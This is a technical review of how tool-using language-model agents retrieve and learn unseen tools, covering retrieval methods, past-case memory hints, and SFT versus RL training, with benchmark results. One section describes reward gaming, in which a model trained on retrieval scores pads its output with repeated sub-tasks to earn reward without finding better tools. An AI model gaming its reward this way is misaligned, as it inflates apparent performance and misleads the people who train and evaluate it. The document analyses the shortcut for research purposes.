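With 30% of the test tools unseen, LoSemB scored 68.5 on the requests that can combine categories, 4.2% below its score when it had seen every tool. The ordinary fine-tuned retriever scored 46.1. The gap was smaller for completed tasks. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, completed 54.3% of tasks with the tools LoSemB found and 45.2% with those from the ordinary retriever. Adding the new tools to LoSemB's index took less than six minutes, while retraining the ordinary retriever took about 11 hours.

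Most of the benefit came from the fourth step, which restricts the candidates to tools with links to similar requests. On requests for tools from one category, LoSemB placed 77.2% of the needed tools in its top three results. The figure fell to 55.9% without this restriction and to 75.6% without the vector correction for new tools. With the restriction in place, the correction added less than two points, although it removed almost all of the distribution shift, reducing the measured divergence from 0.18 to about 0.001.

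This is a practical limitation because a new tool without an example request has no link in the graph and cannot get through the fourth step. If the shop added `list_orders`, someone would first have to supply a request such as "Show me everything I bought last month." Chakraborty and colleagues found that searching past requests lowered accuracy when none of those requests involved the test tools. LoSemB's results therefore apply to new tools that come with example requests, and a tool that comes with only a schema is a harder case.

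### Searching several times

A single search uses one vector to represent everything the user wants. An agent can instead write its own queries and revise them after seeing the results. Dai and colleagues trained agents to do this with reinforcement learning. Their agent, ToolSearcher, can search up to eight times and sees five schemas after each search. It then lists the tools it has chosen.

In one example, a family wanted to go diving in Thailand and needed somewhere good to stay. The agent's first query found the tool for dive sites but not the one for accommodation. Its second query was mainly about accommodation and found that tool. A third search added nothing, and the agent selected the two correct tools.

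During training, ToolSearcher gets a reward for a query only if that query is the first to find a needed tool. It gets a reward for the final selection only if its searches have found all the needed tools, so it cannot get a reward by guessing tool names from memory.

Dai and colleagues trained on requests from ToolBench and tested on AppWorld, whose 457 functions belong to nine simulated apps outside the training catalogue. The table shows their results with Qwen2.5-7B. GSPO and GDPO are variants of the RL method GRPO.

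| Training | Needed tools found | F1 of selection | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 0.327 | 13.3% |
| GSPO | 60.1% | 0.478 | 12.3% |
| GDPO | 69.3% | 0.483 | 27.7% |
| ToolSearcher | 69.7% | 0.514 | 33.4% |

GSPO made the agent much better at selecting tools but did not clearly improve task completion. The number of completed tasks fell from 14 to 13 of the 105 in that part of the test, a drop far too small to show that training did any harm. The share of scenarios in which every task succeeded rose from 2.9% to 5.7%.

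Dai and colleagues also measured the two scores on different tasks, with selection scored on 147 tasks that had reference lists of tools and completion on the 105 others. For the completion test, a separate model, gpt-5-mini, wrote and ran the code using the selected tools. The results therefore cannot show whether choosing better tools for a task made that task more likely to succeed. AppWorld tasks also often have several valid solutions, so an agent can sometimes succeed without every tool on a reference list.

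Even ToolSearcher left out many of the needed tools it found. Its searches returned 69.7% of the needed tools, but its final selections contained only 44.4%. The problem was worse for the untrained model on StableToolBench, where it found 72.4% of the needed tools but scored an F1 of 0.098. A better retriever would have done little for this model, because it left most of what it found out of its selections.

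Not every kind of training carries over, either. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, GSPO lowered F1 on AppWorld from 0.436 to 0.400, while ToolSearcher raised it to 0.562 and increased completion from 15.2% to 37.2%. A developer who can afford a larger model may not need this training. On StableToolBench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.569 without it, compared with 0.513 and 0.531 for the two ToolSearcher agents.

### When the search score becomes the target

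Another way to handle a complex request is to split it into sub-tasks, search for each one and merge the results. Zhao and colleagues argue that if a model is trained to do this with a reward for including the right tools in the merged list, it learns a shortcut. For the shop, it could write "check order 1042", "look up order 1042" and "find order 1042", which gives it three chances to match `get_order` but no better chance of finding `cancel_order`. Repetition may work with familiar tools, whose wording the model has learned to match, but fail with unseen ones.

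Their method, PCTD, instead rewards the improvement over a search with the original request:

*R* = *λ*₁ max(0, *N*ₛₚₗᵢₜ − *N*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰) + *λ*₂ (*C*ₛₚₗᵢₜ − *C*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰).

*N* is a ranking score that is higher when the right tools are near the top, *C* is 1 if the results include every needed tool and 0 otherwise, and the two *λ* values set the weight of each part. The model gets no credit for finding `get_order` if a search using the customer's own words would also have found it. A separate model gives a second reward by comparing the sub-tasks with a human-written version and penalising badly formed ones.

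Zhao and colleagues cite ToolQP, an earlier method whose training rewards include retrieval scores, as evidence of the shortcut. In their tests, it found all the needed tools for 83.6% of requests in familiar areas and 74.3% in held-out areas. This drop is weak evidence, because a retriever with no such training fell further on the same requests, from 61.8% to 42.2%, so the held-out requests were evidently harder for both methods.

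Stronger evidence comes from removing the second reward. PCTD's ranking score then fell by only half a point in familiar areas but by 4.2 points in held-out areas, and repetition rose from about 0.7% to 5.2%, as one would expect from a shortcut that works mainly on familiar tools. However, this version still had the improvement-based reward, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rewarding raw search scores. Such rewards can plausibly teach shortcuts, and a developer can easily check for this by counting repeated sub-tasks and testing on held-out tools.

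### How a past case becomes a hint

A retrieval hint needs a memory of past cases. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe this memory as a set of pairs,

*D* = {(*q*₁, *e*₁), …, (*q*ₙ, *e*ₙ)},

where each *q* is a past request and each *e* records what the agent did. When a new request arrives, the application finds the most similar past requests and copies them into the prompt, together with their records, as examples to follow. In their experiments, an agent for medical records received four past cases, one for detecting network attacks received three, and one for driving received a single case.

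An application can also search again before each step and supply only the next action. Suppose the shop's agent has looked up order 1042 and found that it is still processing.

1. The application combines the customer's request, the call to `get_order` and its result into a search query.
2. It compares the query with stored cases at the same stage. The closest is a customer who wrote, "Where's order 988? Cancel it if you still have it."
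3. It looks up what happened next in that case, which was a call to `cancel_order`.
4. It adds a line to the prompt: "In a similar case, the next step was `cancel_order`."
5. The model reads the hint alongside the current schemas and writes its next call.

Huang and colleagues used a method of this general kind, RAG Planning, as a baseline for FlowAgent.

The hint is correct here, but none of the first four steps compares it with the current schemas. The search only shows that the two cases look alike. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that agent memory systems generally pass on a past experience without explicitly testing whether its actions and assumptions still suit the task.

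### How hints go wrong

The simplest failure is a hint to use a tool the agent no longer has. If the shop replaces `cancel_order` with `void_purchase`, the stored cases will still contain the old name until someone updates them, and an agent that follows them will get an error. The same can happen if the agent copies an argument from a stored case, such as the old order number or a parameter the new tool does not accept.

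*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang et al., 2026) describes a related case with a coding agent. The agent received a trajectory from another machine-learning task, including a call with an argument that a software library had rejected. It based its first steps on the trajectory, ran commands that did not suit the new task, and failed. An agent succeeded when given general advice from the same source, which included adapting to changes in a library's interface. This is a single example, so it does not show how often such failures happen.

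A hint can also come from a similar request that needs a different workflow. "Where's order 1042? Change the address if you still have it" is almost identical to the stored request about order 988, but calling `cancel_order` would be a serious mistake. Xiong and colleagues found that some cases in their agents' memories closely resembled new requests but led to very different outputs when the agents used them as examples.

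Deleting cases that had repeatedly led to poor results helped if the agent could reliably identify them. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, deletion raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% for the medical-records agent and from 63.3% to 67.7% for the network agent when results were scored against the correct answers. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the judge could discard useful cases. In the medical-records memory, the bad cases resembled new requests about as closely as the good ones did, so a stricter similarity threshold would not have separated them.

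Failures are hardest to notice when the model follows a hint that contradicts the current schema. Suppose `cancel_order` keeps its name but is now described as cancelling all of a customer's open orders. The hint still names a real tool, and the call still runs. To avoid the mistake, the model has to give more weight to the description than to an example of past success.

### Evidence that agents copy what they retrieve

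Xiong and colleagues call the tendency to reproduce retrieved cases "experience-following". They found that the more closely a new request resembled the retrieved ones, the more closely the new output resembled the stored outputs. The pattern appeared in all three agents, which mostly used GPT-4o-mini, and also with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

Some of that correlation would exist even without copying, because similar requests often need similar answers. A further experiment shows more directly that the quality of the stored answers affected the new ones. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones, and retrieved the same cases as before, its performance improved at once. When they added errors to its starting memory, performance dropped within 500 tasks.

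Errors can therefore spread from one task to the next. An agent that stores a mistake will later retrieve it as an example. The table compares four rules for what to store. All the agents start from a small set of prepared cases.

| What the agent adds to its memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
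| Cases that an automatic judge accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, most clearly for the first two agents. Storing only verified cases was best for all three. The results in the last row are probably better than a deployed agent would get, because Xiong and colleagues checked each output against a known answer, as a stand-in for human review. The shop could check cancellations almost as well by using its order database, but it couldn't do this for every kind of request.

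They also tested a change in the requests by sorting them into three groups and giving the agents one group after another. Performance generally stayed close to what it was with mixed requests. But the tools stayed the same throughout, so the test doesn't show how the agents would handle a renamed or rewritten schema. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, draws a more cautious conclusion from other research. It reports that agents strongly tend to follow successful trajectories, and that even minor changes in context can then lead to errors.

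These experiments show that agents copy past cases and that unsuitable cases can mislead them. None of the experiments changes a tool's schema while keeping the hint that recommends the tool fixed, so they don't measure how often a current model would follow an outdated hint that contradicts a clear schema. A developer can test this by pairing old hints with rewritten descriptions.

### Where hints help

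Retrieving past trajectories is often very useful when the tools stay the same. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Each agent built a memory from training tasks, then attempted new tasks in the same environment. Retrieving stored trajectories improved success in all nine combinations of model and environment, by 4.7 to 23.3 percentage points over a standard agent without memory.

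Storing rules instead of trajectories was less dependable. ExpeL, which extracts general rules from past cases, raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success on the household tasks from 70.4% to 88.0% but lowered Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3% to 7.2%. A rule can leave out a condition that mattered in the original case. For instance, the shop's agent might turn several successful cancellations into the rule "cancel the order if the customer asks", without the condition that the order hasn't shipped. Following the rule produces new trajectories with the same mistake, and the agent may extract the rule from them again, even after someone deletes it.

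Wang and colleagues' own method stores trajectories rather than rules. It writes new guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. A selector uses past results to decide whether to show the trajectories unchanged or turn them into a pattern to imitate, a plan, or a warning about earlier failures. The method did better than only retrieving trajectories in all nine combinations. Outdated rules cannot stay in memory indefinitely, though mistakes can still persist through the trajectories.

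General advice becomes more useful when the past cases come from a different kind of task. Kim and colleagues gave a coding agent three memories at a time, all from benchmarks other than the one it was attempting. They compared four memory formats, giving GPT-5-mini three attempts at each task.

| Memory from other benchmarks | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 52.3% |
| Full trajectories | 53.4% |
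| Reusable sequences of actions | 53.8% |
| Summaries of what happened and why | 54.6% |
| General insights | 56.0% |

General insights helped most, adding 3.7 points. Full trajectories added only 1.1 points on average and lowered success on two of the six benchmarks, from 31.5% to 27.0% on Terminal-Bench 2 and from 66.7% to 58.3% on MLGym-Bench. The useful insights were mostly about how to work, such as inspecting files before editing them and testing the result. Specific algorithms accounted for 5.5% of the gains.

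Kim and colleagues also looked at tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it. Some memories resembled the task only on the surface and led the agent to make false assumptions, as when it applied a way of writing files in R to a C++ task. Others led it to rely on superficial checks, or to apply a good practice where it didn't belong. Asking a model to choose the memories or to rewrite them led to lower scores than plain similarity search on the three benchmarks tested.

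These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose agents usually did better with trajectories than with stored abstractions. The difference in setting probably explains this. An exact sequence of actions helps if the same actions work in the next task, and does harm if they don't. An unseen tool is closer to the second case. After the shop replaces its tools, an agent should still "check that an order has not shipped before cancelling it", but it can no longer rely on "call `get_order`, then `cancel_order`".

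Other experiments suggest that a memory moved to a new setting helps more if agents can keep updating it. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) gave tool-using agents a memory from another user whose tasks were very different. The memory produced moderate gains even when the agents could not update it. When they could update it, they did about as well as agents that had built their memories from scratch.

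*REINS* (2026) reports a less favourable result for driving rules. On a highway test where lower scores are better, a system with frozen rules from another domain finished at 11.2%, compared with 6.2% when it could add new rules after checking them. Frozen rules from the highway domain finished at 9.6%, so freezing the rules did more harm than moving them from another domain.

Past successes can also guide an agent without appearing in its prompt. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PhGPO*, keep a score for each transition between tools, which rises when the transition occurs in a successful trajectory and gradually decays. The agent then chooses its next tool *a* after tool *b* with a probability proportional to

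*π*(*a*) · *τ*(*b*, *a*)^*β*,

where *π*(*a*) is the model's own probability for the tool, *τ*(*b*, *a*) is the transition's score, and *β* controls how much past success counts. In the shop, repeated success would make `cancel_order` more likely after `get_order`, but the model could still outweigh this with a strong preference for another tool.

On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, this guidance raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 16.7% to 20.3%, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without the decay, old transitions kept their full influence and the success rate was only 16.3%. Gradual decay suits habits that slowly become less useful, but a provider can change a tool suddenly. The shop could catch a renamed tool by checking each hint against the current list of schemas, but this check would miss a tool that keeps its name and arguments and does something new.

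## How supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning teach tool use

The effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL), unlike those of retrieval, last whatever the prompt contains. With SFT, the model learns from tool calls that a person or another model has written, and with RL it learns from its own attempts.

Several research groups have argued that this difference makes RL-trained agents better at handling tools and rules absent from their training data. Some evidence supports this, but the early experiments mostly compared RL with weak forms of SFT.

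### The loss in supervised fine-tuning

Each training example consists of a history *h* (the customer's request and any earlier calls and results), a list of tools *T* and a reference call *c*. The loss for the example is

*L* = −log *π*(*c* | *h*, *T*),

where *π*(*c* | *h*, *T*) is the probability that the model gives to exactly that call. If the probability is 1, the loss is zero. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond ReAct*, use the same loss to teach a model whole plans instead of single calls.

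The model writes a call one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the loss is a sum over the call's tokens:

*L* = −Σᵢ log *π*(*c*ᵢ | *h*, *T*, *c*₁, …, *c*ᵢ₋₁).

In the shop's call to `get_order`, every bracket and quotation mark counts as much toward the training loss as a token of the order number. A model that gets everything right except the prefix "W-" has a low loss on most tokens, but its call still fails. Laskar and colleagues compute the loss only on the tokens in the model's own turns, so the model takes the customer's words and the tool results as input but doesn't learn to write them.

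### Reading the description or recognising the name

A model that uses the tool descriptions can have the same loss as one that only associates orders with the name `get_order`. If both give the name a probability of 0.95, both have a loss of 0.05 on it. The tool list is part of the input, but the loss formula doesn't require the model to use it.

If some examples call the tool `fetch_purchase` instead, the model that reads the name from the schema might still give the correct name a probability of 0.95, while the model that relies on the old name might give it 0.02, for a loss of 3.9. Training on these examples would therefore correct the second model.

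In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training examples always called the four moves Up, Down, Left and Right, and these names play the same role as tool names. When a new prompt renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4, success fell from 98% to zero for Qwen and from 92% to zero for Llama.

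They then kept the new prompt but had the scoring program accept only the old names, and success returned to 93% and 90%. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they ignored the instructions about what to call the moves. Lin, Sang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to respond to the board, which varied from prompt to prompt, and to disregard the part of the prompt that stayed the same.

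A team that includes the same schemas in every training example creates the same conditions. Large public datasets vary the tool list much more. For example, xLAM, which Laskar and colleagues used, covers 4,211 APIs. The effect is probably weaker with such datasets, though Lv and colleagues' tests show that it can still be large in a small set of tools. The effect also varied by task. In a card game, the fine-tuned Qwen model kept some of its ability under two mild rule changes, scoring 23% to 25%, compared with 61% under the original rules.

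### Errors that the examples never contain

Suppose the shop's developers collect 1,000 trajectories and keep only those in which every call succeeded. In these, each call to `get_order` returns an order's status, never "no such order". The average loss covers only the histories in the data, so it is the same whether the model would respond to that error by checking the order number and trying again or by inventing a status.

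The agent will still meet such histories in use, partly because of its own mistakes. If each call has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the agent will make at least one wrong call in 23% of five-call tasks. It then has to continue from a history unlike any in its training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites a 2011 result that training on the learner's own actions can work better than training on an expert's recorded ones, even when the same expert provides the answers for both.

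The model may already know from earlier training how to handle an error message. Successful examples don't add to that knowledge, but they don't necessarily remove it. A developer can add trajectories in which a call fails and the agent repairs it. The loss then covers the repair, but training should not also teach the model to reproduce the faulty call.

### The limiting case of one token per tool

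ToolkenGPT, from 2023, is one of the systems that give each tool its own token. It learned a vector for each tool, and the probability of choosing tool *t* was proportional to

exp(**e**ₜ · **s**),

where **e**ₜ is the tool's vector and **s** is the model's internal summary of the text so far. Training on examples of the tool's use set the vector, so a new tool has none.

An ordinary model writes a tool name such as `list_orders` using tokens already in its vocabulary, so it can produce the name of any new tool. SFT on a fixed set of tool names can make a new name very unlikely, but not impossible.

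### How GRPO turns scores into updates

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples a group of *G* attempts at the same request and compares them with each other. If attempt *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

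Training then raises the following quantity, averaged over many requests:

*J* = (1/*G*) Σᵢ min(*ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*ᵢ) − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀).

- *ρ*ᵢ is the attempt's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. It starts at 1 and rises as the attempt becomes more likely.
- *A*ᵢ sets the direction. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
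- The clip function keeps *ρ*ᵢ between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. With *ε* at 0.2, a good attempt gains nothing more once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, which prevents one lucky success from changing the model too much.
- Taking the minimum switches the limit off when an attempt has moved the wrong way. If a bad attempt has become 1.5 times as likely, the full correction still applies.
- The last term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model *π*₀, and *β* sets its size.

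Laskar and colleagues set the penalty's weight, *β*, to 0.001. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) omitted the penalty in *ToolRL* so that the model could adapt more freely to their output format. They found that training converged faster, with comparable performance.

When an update begins, every *ρ*ᵢ is 1, so apart from the penalty, the first step amounts to SFT on the model's own attempts, with each attempt weighted by its advantage. Unlike in SFT, some weights are negative.

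### A worked example

Laskar and colleagues give a reward of 0.2 for a well-formed call, 0.3 for the right tool name and 0.5 for the right arguments. Suppose the shop's agent makes four attempts to look up order 1042.

| Attempt | Format | Name | Arguments | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order`, W-1042 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| `get_order`, 1042 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
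| `get_order`, W-1024 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Broken JSON | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is √(0.5/4) ≈ 0.354, so the best attempt has an advantage of 0.5/0.354 = 1.41. This follows Qian and colleagues' formula, which computes the variance by dividing by the number of attempts. Software that divides by one less than that would give ±1.22.

The two calls with wrong order numbers have an advantage of zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages them directly. If the first attempt had also used a wrong order number, the rewards would be 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The three wrong calls would then each have an advantage of +0.58, and training would make them more likely. Partial credit can therefore reinforce an error because the other attempts were worse.

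If all four attempts have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect apart from the small penalty term. This is harmless if they are all correct, but if they all leave out the prefix, the model keeps making the same mistake. Before starting RL, Wei and colleagues removed tasks that their model always solved or always failed, which left 787. *ToolVision* (2026), on models that use image tools, points out that discarding the tasks a model always fails can waste useful ones, because the model may be able to solve some of them with a tool.

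The division also removes the size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 would produce the same advantages as those in the table, so training would discourage a call that scored 0.8 as strongly as it discourages the broken JSON in the table.

### What the reward measures

The full rule in Laskar and colleagues' experiments also subtracts 0.1 for each extra call and reduces the argument score for invented arguments. If the reference answer calls no tool, the model gets 1.0 for making no call and 0 for making any.

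These rewards measure a call's agreement with a reference answer, not its consequences. Calling `cancel_order` with W-1042 before checking the order's status would earn 0.2 for its format, while a call with broken JSON would earn nothing. But the broken call would do no harm in the shop, and the cancellation could lose a sale.

Other researchers assign credit differently. *MATCH* (2026) describes Tool-N1, which gives credit only for a completely correct result, and Tool-Zero, which changes how strictly it scores the parts of a call as training proceeds. Qian and colleagues give separate credit for tool names, argument names and argument values, and compared this with three stricter versions, the strictest of which required the whole set of calls to match. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 46.2% accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test,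 with the most detailed reward and 36.7% with the strictest. For a Qwen model with three billion parameters, the difference was only 1.6 points.

When longer reasoning was rewarded, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped from 46.2% to 33.2%, and its success at recognising that no available tool was suitable fell from 56.4% to 4.5%. For the shop, such a model would call a tool for almost any message, including a simple thank-you.

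### Why reinforcement learning might carry over better

RL trains the model on its own mistakes. If the agent tends to write "1042" without the prefix, that call will appear among its attempts and score lower than the correct one. In SFT, the wrong call never appears in the training data. This difference may plausibly explain RL's better results with new tools, but none of the experiments described here isolates its effect on those results.

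RL teaches recovery from errors only if the agent runs its calls during training and continues from the results. Qian and colleagues instead split each trajectory into single steps and supplied the recorded history before each one. Their model received low rewards for wrong calls but never saw the error messages those calls would have caused.

A second conjecture follows from the formulas. Once every sampled attempt at a request succeeds, GRPO stops reinforcing those attempts, while SFT continues to raise the probability of the reference call as long as it is below 1. If the model already calls `get_order` reliably by reading the description, SFT may keep strengthening the link between orders and that name, while GRPO mostly leaves the link unchanged.

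Shenfeld and colleagues tested more thoroughly whether RL stays closer to the starting model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths, science questions and the tool-use dataset ToolAlpaca, using dozens of settings for each method, then measured forgetting with six unrelated tests, including one of instruction-following. At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost many of them. The difference was greatest for maths. On the tool-use task, the SFT models kept some earlier abilities at first, then lost them quickly as their accuracy on it rose.

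The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a toy experiment with images. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's smaller divergence to training on the model's own attempts. A simpler RL method that learned only from successful attempts had the same advantage, which counts against the idea that RL forgets less because it also learns from failures.

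In the toy experiment, SFT forgot less than RL when trained on the correct answers closest to the starting model's own behaviour. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL. The source of the training answers therefore seems to matter more than the formula for learning from them.

These experiments measured forgetting, not performance with new tools. A model that keeps its ability to follow instructions should be better at reading an unfamiliar schema, but the experiments didn't test this. Lin, Sang and colleagues partly tested it, again with Sokoban, by adding a penalty to SFT for moving the weights away from their starting values. With the strongest penalty, Llama's success with renamed moves rose from zero to between 48% and 67%, but its success with the original names dropped from 92% to 77%. Qwen's success with renamed moves rose less, to between 23% and 48%.

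The results with a KL penalty are hard to interpret because two rows of the published table are identical for Llama and Qwen, probably due to a copying error.

### Why reinforcement learning might overfit

Replacing the supervised loss with a reward still leaves it unclear whether the model reads tool descriptions or just recognises familiar tools. An agent that calls `get_order` gets the same reward of 1.0 whether it read the description or called the tool out of habit. With a fixed set of tools, GRPO therefore has no direct way to favour either behaviour.

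Experiments support this concern. In tests by Lin, Sang and colleagues, an RL-trained Qwen model solved 90% of Sokoban puzzles with the original names but only 55% to 76% with new ones, although the change of names did not affect the puzzles' difficulty. It still did far better than a model trained with ordinary SFT, which solved none of the renamed puzzles.

Another risk is a reward that treats every task as solvable, because the agent then never gets a reward for saying that it cannot help. In tests, Lv and colleagues found that their RL agent was poor at recognising impossible tasks. They blame the reward, but this is their interpretation. Laskar and colleagues' reward gives credit for making no call, but this has no effect if the training data contain no examples that require no call. Their version of xLAM has none, while 56.1% of examples in ToolACE, another public dataset, require no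 call.

RL also cannot teach a model an action that it never tries. If the agent writes the correct call to a new tool in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain at least one correct call only 7.7% of the time. The other groups contain no correct call for the model to learn from, whereas a single SFT example would provide one.

There is good evidence that RL can fail at the start of training if the model cannot yet earn rewards. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, found that RL failed completely on an untuned Llama model because its long, rambling answers earned no usable rewards. Lin, Sang and colleagues had to begin with a little SFT. ToolVision claims more generally that RL in practice mostly refines behaviour that SFT has already introduced. Qian and colleagues, however, found that RL worked best without SFT, probably because their starting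 models had already learned to follow instructions.

### The first evidence that reinforcement learning generalises

The phrase "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from Chu and colleagues' experiments with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, with the new values given in the prompt. The other task was street navigation, in which the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and was then told to use relative directions such as "left".

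Chu and colleagues first trained the model with SFT, then continued from the same point with either RL or more SFT, using equal compute. Each task had a text version and an image version. The table shows performance under the changed rules.

| Task | Shared starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
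| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL improved performance in every case, by 3 to 11 points, while further SFT reduced it. The largest gaps between the two methods come mainly from large drops in performance after SFT. In the card game, the RL model still failed at least 85% of the time. The navigation figures are for single steps, so the share of entire routes completed correctly would be lower.

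RL also worked best when the model could revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. In the text card game, allowing ten rounds of feedback raised performance under the changed rules by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points for one round. An agent with only one chance to make the right tool call might therefore benefit much less from RL.

RL could not restore performance under the new rules when it started from a model with too much SFT, and the model kept applying the old rules. Adding RL may also fail to fix other overfitted agents, although the experiments did not involve tool schemas. The change in the navigation task resembles a new set of tool names, but it also changes what the actions mean.

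### ToolRL

Qian and colleagues made the same comparison for tool use. They trained four models with GRPO on 4,000 examples, using four attempts per request, and compared them with models trained with SFT on the same examples. A quarter of the examples had random tool and argument names, taken from the Hammer project. The table shows overall accuracy on BFCL.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
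| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4% | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% | 42.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 36.5% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 44.2% | 44.1% |

GRPO did clearly better than SFT for the three Qwen models and no better for Llama. On API-Bank, it did better for all four. The largest gap there was 17.6 points, for Qwen2.5-7B, mostly because SFT lowered that model's score from 62.5% to 47.1%, while GRPO raised it to 64.7%.

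An SFT model that performs worse than it did before fine-tuning is a weak baseline. Part of the problem may be that Qian and colleagues' SFT examples included reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, which the smaller models had to imitate. GRPO scored only the format and the tool calls, so each model could keep its own way of reasoning. The experiment therefore compares two training recipes that differ in more than the use of SFT or RL.

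Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.2% on BFCL when it had SFT on all 4,000 examples before GRPO, compared with 58.4% for GRPO alone. The smaller Qwen models that began with SFT earned higher rewards in training but did worse on the tests, so a rising training reward is poor evidence that an agent will generalize. Llama again differed, scoring slightly higher after both stages.

The results for unseen tools are only suggestive, because Qian and colleagues did not separate the tests by whether each tool had appeared in training. They tested Qwen2.5-3B on unfamiliar programming languages and on recognising irrelevant tools, and the GRPO model did best on both. They say that recognising irrelevant tools was not part of training, but half of their training examples came from ToolACE, which they chose because it teaches a model when to answer without a tool.

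Multi-turn tasks remained very hard. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on these from 4.3% to 18.1%, but the other three models scored below 4%. These models are small and old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

### PEARL

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, report some of the most favourable results for RL on longer tasks. Their system has a planner, which chooses a sequence of tools before anything runs, and an executor, which fills in the arguments and makes the calls. GRPO trains only the planner. If the reference plan has *m* steps, the reward is

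*R* = (number of steps with the right tool in the right position) / *m*.

In the shop, the plan "`get_order`, then `cancel_order`" would earn a reward of 1.0. Adding a harmless `get_customer` at the beginning would shift both tools out of position and reduce the reward to zero. Wang, Lu and colleagues describe the reward as discouraging plans that are too long, but this formula does not penalize unnecessary tools at the end.

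All the trained systems used Qwen2.5-7B. They were trained on ToolHop, whose tasks need about four tool calls on average, and were also tested on 100 tasks from another benchmark, T-Eval.

| System | ToolHop | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| SFT | 46.2% | 49.0% |
| PEARL | 56.5% | 77.0% |

The untrained model scored 15.2 points higher on T-Eval than on ToolHop, so the T-Eval tasks were evidently easier. The SFT model scored only 2.8 points higher on T-Eval, while PEARL scored 20.5 points higher. This suggests that much of what the model learned from SFT was specific to ToolHop, while PEARL's gains carried over. With only 100 tasks, PEARL's score is uncertain by about 8 points either way, but its lead over SFT is too large to be due to chance.

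RL is probably not the only cause of that lead. Before the test, PEARL's executor tried out each tool for up to ten rounds and stored examples of successful calls. The SFT model had no such practice. Without this exploration, PEARL's success rate on ToolHop fell from 56.5% to 33.9%, below the SFT model's, and the share of failed calls rose from 3.8% to 24.1%. If the executor also explored the T-Eval tools, as the method prescribes, those tools were unseen only by the planner.

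A fairer test would give both systems the same executor and train one planner with SFT and the other with GRPO. Wang, Lu and colleagues did not report such a test. They found that GPT-4o's success on ToolHop rose from 49.0% to 55.5% when it used the trained planner's plans. The plans therefore helped another model, but this result does not show whether SFT could have taught the same planning.

The ablation supports giving credit for each step. When Wang, Lu and colleagues replaced this with a single reward for completing the task, success on ToolHop dropped to 23.4%. A planner rewarded only for a correct final answer gets little information about which of four tools was wrong.

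### The reply that varied prompts are enough

Lin, Sang and colleagues argue that SFT failed in earlier comparisons mostly because of its training examples. Chu and colleagues had trained with one fixed set of rules. Lin, Sang and colleagues instead gave the four Sokoban moves new random names in every example and stated in the prompt what each name meant. Relying on names from earlier examples would produce a wrong answer, so the model had to read the prompt.

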